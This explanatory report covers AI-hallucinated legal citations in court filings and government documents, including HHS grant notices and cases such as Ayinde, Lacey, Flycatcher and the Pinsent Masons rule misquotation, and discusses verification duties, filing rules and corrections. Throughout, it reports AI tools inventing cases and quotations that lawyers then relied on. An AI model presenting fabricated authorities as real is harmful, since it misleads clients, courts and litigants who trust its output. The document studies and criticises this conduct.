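The Australian government has also planned contract clauses that hold consultants fully responsible for their work "regardless of whether generative AI is used", according to the Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. In December 2025 the government was still reviewing Deloitte's place on its list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

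### The US teen pregnancy grants

If somebody sues over an official document, their lawyers may check its sources. In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) set new conditions for its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program grants. Every grantee would have to teach "body literacy", which HHS described as an understanding of how healthy bodies function. The funding notices cited seven publications on the subject. Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education group sued in July, and one of their lawyers, Kate Talmor, looked up all seven publications.

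Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes a sworn declaration about articles that HHS cited. According to the declaration, two of the articles do not exist. Three others name real authors but the wrong journals, and their titles resemble those of articles that the same authors published elsewhere. Those real articles do not support HHS's claims either. One, which HHS had cited on how adolescents make sexual decisions, is a study of sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners. The plaintiffs did not challenge the remaining two articles.

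On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper ruled largely on other grounds. He explains in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that Congress had funded the program to support local projects "proven to reduce teen pregnancy", along with promising ones that needed more study. By law, three-quarters of the money goes to programs that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. HHS wanted body literacy in those programs too, although it conceded in its notice that there was a "near absence" of standards for teaching it. According to Public Citizen, whose lawyers represent the plaintiffs, Cooper found the new policy "likely arbitrary and capricious", the legal test for government action that is unreasonable or unexplained.

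His comment on the citations is one sentence in a 61-page opinion. He wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cite studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" in question, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He was describing what the citations look like, and made no finding that anyone at HHS used a language model.

The ruling is also provisional. Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out the policy until he decides the case. Langreo (2026) reported that the order did not restore the funding HHS had cancelled in June for more than 50 programs.

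Some commentary overstated the facts. Techdirt ran the headline *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies*, but the order contains no such instruction and does not mention AI. Crosscheck writes that five of the seven footnotes "were not real", but its own list shows two invented articles and three real ones with the wrong details.

Crosscheck also observes that the false citations appear exactly where HHS needed evidence and had none. This is consistent with Demir's finding that models often supply a wrong authority when the right one is missing. But a careless or dishonest human writer could produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't show how the citations got there. Proof would have to come from HHS's drafts or the people who wrote them.

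### Checking a rule

With a statute or regulation, the check has to establish that the rule applies to this organisation on this date.

Checking a legal citation starts with the official text. Governments publish their laws online, for example on Australia's Federal Register of Legislation and the European Union's EUR-Lex. Searching the Australian register for section 42UC would have shown within a minute that Deloitte's footnote was wrong. A law firm's summary or a regulator's web page can help a reader find the rule but should not replace the official text.

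Next, the checker should establish which date's law applies. A report on something that happened last March should use the law as it stood then, while for a policy that staff will use next year, the checker has to look for changes that legislators have passed but that have not yet taken effect. Official sites often offer a consolidated version, which merges later amendments into the original text, and the checker should confirm which date it represents. An amending act may also contain transitional rules that never appear in the consolidated version, such as one that keeps the old deadline for cases already under way.

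Organisations were applying outdated rules long before chatbots. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF: when the law is changed but the system isn't* describes how the framework wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 payments. The government had amended the law on cancelling benefits without updating its procedures and software, so the software kept applying a rule that had once been correct.

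Legislators often leave much of the detail in a statute to a minister or regulator, who sets it out in delegated legislation. This is binding law even though parliament did not write it. A statute may require a report "within the prescribed period" and leave the number of days to a regulation. In a small example of the confusion this causes, one of Deloitte's footnotes cited the Social Security (Administration) Act but linked to a ministerial determination made under it.

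Definitions come next, because ordinary words can have special meanings in law. "Day" may or may not include weekends, and "incident" may cover only events above a certain size. Definitions are usually at the beginning or end of an act, far from the rule that uses them, so a model that retrieves only the rule will miss them. Exceptions can be just as far away. Searching the whole act for the section's number can help find them, since a provision that limits section 12 will normally mention section 12.

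Regulators also issue guidance to explain how they interpret the law. It is usually not binding in the way a statute is, and an organisation can depart from it if it complies with the law another way. But statutes give some codes of practice legal force, so the checker has to find out whether the document is one of these. The policy should use "must" for what the law requires and "should" for what the regulator recommends, a distinction that both models and people tend to blur.

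The document should record the section number, the version, the date of the check and the checker's name. Deloitte did part of this in one footnote, citing the government's Social Security Guide as "Version 1.329, 12 May 2025". The guide had changed by August, but readers could still tell which text the team had used.

### A hypothetical: the wrong deadline

The company, regulation and events in this example are invented. Larkfield Pay processes card payments. Section 12 of the Payment Outages Regulation originally gave companies five working days to report a serious outage. An amendment cut this to three days from 1 July 2026. Under section 2, a "day" includes weekends and public holidays. The regulator's web guide still gives the old period.

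| 2026 | What happens | What would stop the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | A compliance officer asks a chatbot for the reporting deadline. It answers "five working days" and cites section 12. | Opening section 12 in the official register, in the current version, and reading the definition of "day". |
| 10 September | The officer writes the deadline into the company's incident policy. A manager reads the policy and approves it. | The manager opening section 12 as well. The policy alone gives no sign of a problem, because five working days is a perfectly normal deadline. |
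| 21 September | A trainer copies the deadline onto a slide and into a staff quiz. | Comparing the slide with the regulation. Comparing it with the policy would only confirm the error, and so would the quiz. |
| 8 October | Staff notice a serious outage on a Thursday. The incident team enters Thursday 15 October in its calendar as the deadline. | Looking up the rule again at the start of a real incident. After this, nothing is likely to prevent a late report. |
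| 14 October | The team files the report and believes it is a day early. | Nothing. The report was due on Sunday 11 October and is three days late. A lawyer who reads section 12 now can only make sure that the company admits it. |

The chatbot's citation was correct, and a citation checker that tests only whether section 12 exists and deals with outage reports would have passed it. The officer could also have checked the answer against the regulator's web guide and found that they matched.

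A partial check would not have been enough either. If the officer had found the amendment but skipped the definition, and had written "three working days" into the policy, the team would have aimed for Tuesday 13 October and still been two days late.

Each person after the first also had more reason to trust the deadline. The officer had only a chatbot's answer, but by October the incident team had an approved policy, a training course and a quiz that everyone had passed, all based on that answer. If the policy had carried a note such as "section 12, version in force 1 September 2026, checked by [name]", somebody would have had to open the regulation to fill it in.

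### Private companies

In both the Australian and American cases, a government published the documents and outsiders found the errors by reading them. Even the Australian finance department learned of Deloitte's errors from the press, according to The Greens. Neither case involves a private company that broke a rule because of a model error.

A company's incident policy is normally private. If Larkfield were real, its regulator would see a late report, which the company might blame on human error. To trace the delay to a chatbot, an investigator would need the saved conversation, the policy drafts and an employee who remembered where the deadline came from. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how often such breaches happen.

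Some companies might not be able to tell whether a model caused a particular mistake if they do not track where their staff use AI. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates accountants, warned that the four largest accounting firms were failing to monitor how AI and automated tools affected the quality of their audits, Paoli reported. The warning was about audits and did not address misstated rules.

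## Who must check: duties, filing rules and review within firms

Contracts and the organisation's own policies mostly determine whether anyone has to check a compliance document. Lawyers have a professional duty to check their work, including advice to clients as well as court papers. The rules behind this duty predate language models, but since 2023 courts have had to decide how far it extends when a chatbot, a colleague or even a client did the research.

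### What a signature certifies

In US federal courts, the person who signs a brief or motion is responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11, the signer certifies that its legal contentions are "warranted by existing law" or by a serious argument for changing the law. They certify this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", so they must make a reasonable inquiry but do not guarantee that the contentions are correct. A lawyer who reads a difficult opinion carefully but misunderstands it has probably met this duty, while one who cites an invented case without looking it up has not. Self-represented litigants have the same duty when they sign their own papers, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations.

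Rule 11 does not mention AI, and appeals courts have dealt with AI errors without a special rule. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the Sixth Circuit's April 2026 decision in *United States v. Farris*. The court based a duty to verify on competence and candour "no matter the tools attorneys use" and listed six steps for meeting it. Two months earlier, in *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit had pointed to the many news stories, training sessions and judicial warnings about hallucinations, which make it hard for a lawyer to claim ignorance.

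The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how existing ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, but most states base their conduct rules on the association's model. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not have to reread every contract it later summarises, but anything submitted to a court needs a full check, including its citations. Managing partners must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that people follow them.

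The allowance for tested tools is sensible, but it relies heavily on the test, and a tool with a substantial error rate can still get a perfect score in a small trial.

### The solicitor who relied on his client

In England, solicitors run the case and deal with the client, and they hire barristers to draft arguments and appear in court. Each may assume that the other has checked the law. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two High Court judges considered two cases together and largely rejected that assumption.

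The judges held that anyone who uses AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources before advising a client or addressing a court. Lawyers who rely on somebody else's AI research must check it too, just as they would have to check a trainee's work. Authoritative sources include the government's free legislation website, the National Archives' free database of judgments, and the databases of reputable legal publishers.

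One of the two cases was a claim for £89.4 million by Hamad Al-Haroun against Qatar National Bank. Al-Haroun did legal research himself with public AI tools, search engines and other websites, and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, relied on that research in a witness statement without checking it. A court assistant later checked 45 citations that had reached the judge. Eighteen were to cases that did not exist, including one attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, the judge reading the papers. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point they were cited for.

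Hussain could have caught this by looking up a few of the cases. A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against making the application but, according to Hussain's lawyer, did not point out that the citations were fake. The High Court did not refer the barrister to his regulator, partly because it was Hussain who had put the material before the court. The judges found it "extraordinary" that a lawyer was relying on his client for legal research.

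The other case concerned a homeless man, Frederick Ayinde, who wanted Haringey council to house him while it reviewed his application. Sarah Forey, a barrister still in training, drafted grounds that cited five nonexistent cases and misstated the Housing Act by describing a power to provide accommodation as a duty. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that had hired her, did not normally check barristers' citations. Neither its solicitor nor its paralegal had considered that a barrister would cite a case that did not exist.

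The council's solicitor could not find the cases and said so. The paralegal repeatedly asked Forey for copies but never received them. Forey instead drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". The supervising solicitor told the paralegal to change "I" and "me" to "we" and send it. The High Court cleared the paralegal, who had passed everything up to her supervisor, but found the solicitor's response inadequate because the problem was plain from the council's letter. Forey denied using AI. The judges thought she had either used it and untruthfully denied it or deliberately put in the fake cases, but did not decide which.

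A solicitor can find out in a few minutes whether five cases exist, and can leave the slow work of reading them to the barrister who chose them. This weakens the objection that the ruling makes a charity pay for the same research twice, first by a specialist barrister and then by its own solicitor. The law centre has since told its staff to check every citation from a barrister.

The judges also placed responsibility on heads of chambers and managing partners. They said that regulators had published plenty of guidance but that it had not been enough, and that these leaders must now take practical measures to make sure that people comply. In future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether they have done so.

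### Work that changes hands

The published cases are detailed enough to show how review within firms fails. They cannot show how often it works, because judges do not write about errors that reviewers catch inside a firm.

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute, two law firms represented the same client. According to the 2025 sanctions order from the Central District of California (C.D. Cal.), Trent Copeland of Ellis George used several AI tools to produce an outline and sent it to K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked the material into a ten-page brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Copeland did not check the research, and the K&L Gates lawyers, who did not know where it came from, did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm looked up the citations.

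The opposing lawyers could not have flagged the errors, because both sides filed at the same time. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to settle disputes over evidence, found the problem because the brief had partly persuaded him and he wanted to read the cases it cited. He emailed the lawyers about two that he could not verify. Later that day K&L Gates sent a version that omitted those two but contained about half a dozen other errors, and an associate thanked him for his help. The firm had treated the two cases as isolated mistakes. Two untraceable cases in one brief are a reason to ask where the research came from, and asking would have exposed the other errors.

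Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading New York firm, already had rules meant to prevent AI errors in its filings when it filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy court on 9 April 2026. Nine days later, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised to the judge for AI hallucinations in the motion. The firm requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they get access to generative AI, and teaches them to "trust nothing and verify everything". Whoever prepared the motion did not follow the policy. The firm also reviews all legal citations, whatever their source, but that review missed both the invented material and what seem to have been manual errors. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the apology, did not explain why.

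His list of corrections covers 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many of the corrections are trivial, such as a page number or a capital letter, but one removes words the motion had quoted from the Bankruptcy Code. Lawyers at the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Part of the motion asked the judge to act before hearing anyone else, so he could have relied on it before the opposing lawyers read it.

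Pinsent Masons, an international law firm, asked a London court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to other practitioners because he was changing firms. There was no opponent to catch a mistake in the application, and judges normally grant such requests without a hearing, in time that nobody sets aside for the work. In March 2026 Judge Mullen asked what power he had to release a departing liquidator from liability, which the firm had also requested. The firm's reply quoted wording for rule 12.37(5) of the Insolvency Rules that appeared to grant that power (Mullen, 2026, *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*). The real rule 12.37(5) covers who may apply when the departing office-holder is an administrator.

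A junior lawyer had asked an AI tool what the legislation said instead of looking it up. According to Legal Cheek (2026), the tool repeatedly warned the junior to check the answer against authoritative sources. City AM's *Pinsent Masons is not the only City law firm* adds that the tool said it was "not fully confident" of the exact wording. Mullen knew that part of the rules and was surprised by a power he had never noticed. He looked up the rule on the free government website, then searched all the Insolvency Rules for phrases from the quotation and found none.

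The firm replied in a letter that the wording was a "summary conclusion", not a direct quotation. The junior had used AI to prepare that letter too. Law Gazette reported that Mullen found a senior associate, Samantha Poulton, and a partner, Steven Cottee, had failed to supervise the junior properly. Neither seems to have known that AI was involved, but Canadian Lawyer's *Judge lambasts two-time artificial intelligence misuse by global firm Pinsent Masons* reports that Mullen thought his query should have led Poulton to investigate.

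City AM argues that the associate and the partner are to blame, because the client had hired the partner. That is fair at least for the second letter. By then the judge had told the firm that the words appeared nowhere in the rules, and any supervisor could have confirmed this within minutes. A supervisor who reads only the draft has nothing to compare it with and sees just a confidently worded letter with a rule number and italics.

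The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, also had a second prosecutor review a decision. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case against a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. In her written record, she relied three times on *R v J*, a 2024 appeal decision that does not exist. Six days later the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026). The boy's lawyers discovered the error only after the CPS disclosed the record in October.

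The prosecutor then explained that she had meant *R v JTB*, a real decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that her propositions were not in that case either. The High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge because it found nothing wrong with the principles themselves. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, notes that the judges did not explain how the citation got into the record, so the judgment does not establish that a language model made it up.

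A single search would have shown the Chief Crown Prosecutor that *R v J* did not exist. But senior people approving a decision tend to check whether the outcome is right, and an invented authority for a mostly uncontroversial point does not make the outcome look wrong.

The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) admitted citing two hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal. The cases first appeared in its grounds of opposition, and a junior barrister copied them into another document. Nobody noticed them when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed, according to Legal Cheek's *CPS caught using fake AI cases in High Court* (2026). Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reported that the CPS told the judge the "operative cause" was the human failure to verify. The barrister may well have assumed that a document from the prosecuting authority had already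 been checked. That assumption becomes more natural each time a citation is copied, although copying is no evidence that anyone checked it.

A firm from another state often works with local counsel, a lawyer admitted in the court hearing the case, who files papers that others have written and may have almost no time to read them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct over a brief with AI-generated authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

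Local counsel could have checked the citations or refused to file until somebody had. The brief's late arrival explains why he did neither, but the judge still found him in breach. LoDuca, who signed Schwartz's work in *Mata* without reading the cases, had far more time, and he misled the judge when questioned. Sparing a lawyer who admits fault encourages candour, but it could also make late delivery convenient for everyone involved. Local counsel can prevent this by refusing any brief that arrives without a record of the citation check.

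### Experiments on trusting a machine

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes several recent experiments on it. None of them tested lawyers, so they apply to legal review only by analogy.

In one study, researchers at Lancaster University and elsewhere asked people to classify images using guidance that was right only half the time. They told some participants that the guidance came from humans and others that it came from AI. Among those who believed it came from AI, people with a more positive attitude to AI did worse. The researchers found no such difference among those who believed it came from humans.

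A second team simulated drone warfare. Participants decided whether each image showed civilians or enemy combatants and whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' initial judgments were mostly right, but they reversed most of those the robot disagreed with, even though the researchers had shown them pictures of what a drone strike does to civilians. High stakes did not stop them from deferring to the robot. Unlike lawyers, however, they could not look up the right answer, so their failure differs from that of a lawyer who does not check a database.

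In an experiment at the Wharton business school, participants who earned cash for right answers and learned after each item how they had done deferred less to faulty AI, but they still deferred. Legal work rarely offers that kind of feedback, and a lawyer who skips a check and happens to be right may conclude that checking is unnecessary.

An experiment at Boston University comes closest to the situation in a law firm because it measured whether students checked ChatGPT's work. The researchers warned students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them tasks of both kinds with a time limit meant to mimic a real deadline. Students warned about summaries checked significantly more of them, but the warning about mathematics had no significant effect. Some students already trusted the software's mathematics, and some blamed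 the time limit.

This fits what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, where the training was emphatic and the motion was urgent. Training may work better if it addresses the outputs that people wrongly consider safe, such as the text of a statute. But the junior using the Pinsent Masons tool did not open the rules even though it gave this kind of warning more than once. A firm could learn more by giving its reviewers a brief with planted errors, telling half of them that AI drafted it and half that a colleague did, and counting how many authorities each group opened.

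### Four proposals for filing rules

If warnings and general duties are not enough, courts can set specific filing rules, such as requiring parties to disclose their use of AI. The Federal Court of Canada, for example, requires a declaration when a document prepared for a case contains AI-generated content.

*Lacey* is the best argument for disclosure. If Copeland had labelled his outline, the lawyers at K&L Gates would probably have read it more sceptically, and a judge may do the same with a labelled brief. But a label does not show whether anybody checked the citations. Many people also do not know that they have used AI. Forey told the High Court that she might have relied on AI-written summaries in search results without realising what they were. Legal databases now have AI built in, and Demir mentions filings, reviewed by a federal court in October 2026, whose author had taken propositions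 from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Once most briefs carry the label, judges will learn little from it.

Disclosing the use of a language model takes little effort for self-represented litigants, but it may be unfair, because honest disclosure invites suspicion while litigants who say nothing may escape notice. Disclosure seems more useful inside a firm, where the person receiving a draft can still act on it.

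A requirement to certify that cited authorities exist applies whatever tool the writer used. Florida amended its rules in May 2026 to require this certification. Demir reports that Texas has proposed requiring signers to represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, and that the State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate.

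Supporters can argue that a specific promise is harder to make carelessly than a general one. A lawyer can sign under Rule 11 with a vague sense of having made a reasonable inquiry, but a lawyer asked to confirm that every quotation is genuine may stop to consider whether anyone checked. A specific promise would also settle in advance whether a reasonable inquiry includes looking up the sources.

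Critics can answer that lawyers already make this promise and break it. Dietderich acknowledged in his apology that a local bankruptcy rule made his firm responsible for the accuracy of its filings, yet the firm still filed the motion. People soon sign a standard paragraph without reading it. A certificate confirming only that the cited authorities exist would also not catch real authorities that do not support the claim. The Texas wording is better because it covers quotations and holdings, though courts would have to distinguish a fabricated holding from an honest misreading.

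The burden on self-represented litigants depends on how the rule is worded. California's proposal changes a professional rule, so it binds only lawyers. The Texas proposal would cover anyone who signs a filing, including a person who cannot confirm an unpublished decision because they have no subscription to a legal database. A fairer rule would let that person write "I could not find a copy of this case" beside the citation, so that they don't have to either risk vouching for a case they could not check or leave out a good authority.

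Courts could also run every filing through a citation checker. This would help most where there is no opponent, or where a judge may act before the opponent replies. It would treat both sides alike and could warn self-represented litigants before the mistake harms them. The software need not be expensive. The four decision models in Demir's test cost less than six cents per 1,000 questions, compared with 66 cents for the most accurate generative model.

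False alarms are the main objection. Suppose a court receives 1,000 briefs with 20 case citations each, and 1% of the 20,000 citations are fabricated. A checker that relied on CourtListener, which lacks about one in ten citations, would flag the 200 fabricated ones and about 2,000 real ones. A clerk with Westlaw who needed a minute for each could check them all in about 37 hours, a modest amount of work for a court. If the court passed the flags on to litigants instead, people without Westlaw would have to show that cases they could not open were real.

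Screening would also miss many errors. Software that checks case citations would not have checked the rule that Pinsent Masons quoted, and no current software reliably detects when a real case does not support the claim it is cited for. Lawyers who expect the court to catch their errors might also check less themselves. A court that screens filings should therefore tell the filer which citations it could not find, allow time for a response, and draw no conclusion from a clean result.

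Free access to case law would help with all of these checks. In Canada, the law societies that regulate lawyers fund CanLII, a website where anyone can read judgments and legislation for free. Self-represented litigants, journalists and compliance officers can use it to look up cited cases. In the United States, a fuller open collection would help people without a subscription trace unpublished decisions and would reduce false alarms from citation checkers.

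The arguments against free access to judgments are about money and privacy. Somebody has to collect, format and maintain the judgments, and commercial publishers add page numbers and warnings about overruled cases that a bare collection lacks. Judgments also contain painful details about families and crimes, which become much easier to find once anyone can search the text for free.

Free access to legal sources does not ensure that lawyers check them, either. Canadian courts have received invented cases despite the free database CanLII, as in *Zhang v. Chen* (2024) in British Columbia. In *Ayinde* the judges held that a lack of subscriptions was at most marginal mitigation, because Forey could have searched the National Archives' website or visited the library of her Inn of Court, her professional body. The Pinsent Masons junior needed only a free government page to check.

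Self-represented people, by contrast, may not know that the free sources exist. The High Court's appendix describes a tax appeal in which Mrs Harber relied on nine invented tribunal decisions that she said had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office". When the tribunal challenged them, she asked how it could be sure that the tax authority's cases were genuine. It replied that the authority had supplied the full judgments, which were also on public websites, but she had never heard of those websites.

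Her question suggests requiring a copy of each authority or a link to it in a recognised database, which may do more than any certificate. The copy would have to come from the database, not from a chatbot as in *Mata*. To link to a case, the person filing would have to find it, and the reader could then open it with one click. The rule would be harsh where free databases have gaps, so it depends on public access. It would not show whether the case supports the argument, but anyone who doubted that could read the case at once.

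### Who else may bear the loss

Penalties on lawyers do not fully compensate everyone harmed by their errors. Wilner refused to consider the *Lacey* brief or grant the access to evidence requested in it, so the client lost that dispute over evidence through no fault of her own. State Farm's lawyers put the cost of their own brief and the hearing at nearly $25,000 and recovered $5,000.

A client in that position can sue for negligence. The Bar Council warned English barristers of such claims in guidance that the High Court quotes. The lawyer's professional insurer would usually pay any damages, although policies often exclude fines and court sanctions. Insurers therefore have a reason to ask about citation checks before they renew a policy.

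People who neither hired the lawyer nor used the tool may seek damages from the tool's maker. In 2026 Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped a woman attack a settlement she had reached with the insurer, and that this amounted to practising law without a licence. To win, Nippon Life would have to persuade a court that OpenAI should be liable for what a user chose to file. Warnings like those the Pinsent Masons junior ignored would help a maker's defence, even though the Boston experiment suggests that users often do not act on them.

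## Responding when an error is found: correction and sanctions

How a lawyer responds after a false citation is found can affect the penalty as much as the citation itself. Judge Castel made this point in *Mata*, and federal appeals courts repeated it in 2026. In February the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had "accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming". In June the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each in *Lnu v. Blanche* and suspended them from practising before it for six months. According to the legal-data company Vaquill (2026), the judges wrote that lesser penalties might have been warranted if the lawyers had disclosed their use of AI and apologised when they asked to correct their brief.

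### Reporting the error

On 20 June 2025 Steven Feldman filed a brief for Affable Avenue, a defendant in a New York trademark suit. Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, found that at least thirteen of the cases it cited did not exist and that eight real ones did not contain the words quoted from them. Two days later he emailed Feldman a list of the errors and asked him to withdraw the brief by five o'clock the next day and tell the court why. Feldman promised corrections but gave no date, so MacMull allowed him one more day. Feldman then falsely claimed to have notified the court already, as Judge Katherine Polk Failla recounts in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*. MacMull wrote to her on 26 June.

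His handling of it suggests a procedure for anyone who finds false citations in another party's filing:

1. Look up every citation in the document, including the ones that look fine, and record what each reference leads to.
2. Send the filer the full list, with a short deadline for telling the court.
3. If the deadline passes, send the court the list and the emails.
4. Leave the repairs to the filer. Feldman repeatedly asked MacMull to check his replacement brief, and MacMull refused. If he had agreed, he would have been doing Affable's legal research while working for somebody else.

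The warning in step 2 is optional, at least in Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears business disputes. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the defendants pointed out false citations in their reply brief in January 2026, and the plaintiffs' lawyer complained that they should have discussed the matter with him first. The judge, Will (2026), answered that there is "nothing to negotiate or compromise" when a lawyer gives a court false citations. A warning is still worth sending if there is time, because a filer who carries on after one can hardly claim not to have known, and judges count carrying on as evidence of bad faith.

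An opponent without a lawyer may not be able to do any of this. A federal judge in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 partly because his fake citations could have misled a self-represented litigant, as Sawicki (2025) reported in *Conn. Atty Fined $500 For AI-Generated Errors In Wage Suit*. Such a litigant can still tell the court which cases they could not find and ask it to order the other side to provide copies.

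### Correcting the record

The day after the defendants raised the problem, the plaintiffs' lawyer in *Leiske* admitted that he had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations himself, and he filed a corrected version. But the correction mostly removed quotation marks. The new brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil* for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interests, almost always have a financial stake in the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and contains no such idea.

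Deleting the quotation marks turned a misquotation into a misgrounded citation, which is harder to catch. The lawyer also told the court in writing that the authorities "are real" and support his arguments. On 1 July Will ordered him and his firm to explain themselves, without imposing a penalty. She asked who had entered the prompts, what instructions were given to the paralegal who checked the citations, why the false propositions had stayed in, and whether the lawyer had read the opinions before filing the correction.

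Other corrections have failed in similar ways. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers in Oregon deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases had supported, and the judge called this a cover-up, according to Vaquill. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases, as Masnick (2026) reported in *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases*.

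A lawyer responded better in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), in the Northern District of Mississippi. After the judge found two nonexistent cases in a brief, Shauncey Hunter Ridgeway, who had signed the brief without checking it, arranged a review of every citation in all her client's filings since the case had reached that court. She gave the judge a chart of the results, which saved the judge from having to find the other errors herself. The chart listed further misstatements of law, an invented quotation, and one of the fake cases in a second filing.

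For the person who filed the document, a proper correction has six steps.

1. Tell the court and the opponent at once that the document contains false citations, and ask to withdraw it. In *Lnu* the Ninth Circuit instructed lawyers to do this immediately and to disclose the source of the error. Waiting until the new version is ready leaves the judge relying on the old one.
2. Tell the client, who may need another lawyer's advice because the first one now has a reputation to protect.
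3. Recheck the whole document and everything else that the same person or tool produced for the case.
4. For each false citation, decide whether the statement it supported is true. If no real authority supports the statement, delete it, and mark the deletion so that the judge can see what has gone.
5. Explain what happened, including which tool was involved, who checked its output and why the check failed. Save the prompts and drafts, because the court may ask for them.
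6. Change the procedure that failed. Langham (2026) describes a firm that now requires a saved copy of the opinion for every quotation, which the responsible lawyer has to download and read.

There is usually no judge to notify about an error in a compliance document. A company that finds a wrong deadline in a policy should tell everyone who uses the policy, correct the training material based on it, and find out whether anybody has already missed the real deadline. If somebody has, the company may have to report the missed deadline to its regulator.

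### How Feldman's client lost

Judge Failla ordered Feldman to explain why she should not penalise him. His answer came a day late and included a new false quotation, which attributed to *Mata* words from a law firm's web page about the case. In August, while waiting for his hearing, he filed a draft reply brief that cited "Himmelstein v. Comcast" with a page reference that leads to a criminal appeal. He had meant a different *Himmelstein* case, which he had cited correctly earlier in the suit.

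At the hearing he said under oath that he had used AI programs to check his original brief over several rounds, and admitted that he had never fully checked the citations himself. He knew that he could use Westlaw or LexisNexis at a bar association library but said he had not had time to go. When Failla said that a quarter of his cases did not exist, he corrected the figure to 14 out of 60.

A judge in that court weighs five things when considering a penalty that ends the case: whether the lawyer acted in bad faith, how far the misconduct harmed others, whether it was part of a pattern, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and whether it is likely to happen again. Failla found against Feldman on all five. On 5 February 2026 she struck out Affable's papers and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a ruling on its defence, with the amount of damages to be decided later. In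 October she ordered Feldman to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the errors, and noted that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

The heaviest part of the penalty, the default judgment, fell on the client, Affable, although all of Judge Failla's misconduct findings concerned its lawyer, Feldman. She relied on an old rule that a party is bound by its chosen lawyer's conduct. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable could sue Feldman for malpractice. Affable would normally have to show that a competent lawyer would have got it a better result, and Feldman or his insurer would have to be able to pay.

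Failla wrote that she had considered whether a lesser penalty would be enough. She had already warned Feldman and refused to let him replace his brief, but had not removed him from the case. Removing him and giving Affable time to hire another lawyer would also have stopped the false filings. This would have prolonged the suit, and the other parties had already spent a lot of time on his citations, but that seems a smaller harm than Affable losing by default.

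### Errors on both sides

In *Withers*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over unpaid legal fees. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find four cases cited by the city's lawyers or two cited by the plaintiff's lawyers. Neither side had noticed the other's fake cases. If she had not looked the cases up herself, she might have decided the suit on cases that neither side had checked.

Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a Mississippi lawyer whose signature appeared on them. Kathryn Williams, for the city, had used research software, and Aycock found that she knew it was not designed to cover Mississippi law. Her firm's policy required her to verify the software's output. Kathleen Wilson, for the plaintiff, had used a drafting program called First Drafts and said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. The Mississippi lawyers,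 Ridgeway and Mark McClinton, had not read the citations and did not know that anyone had used AI.

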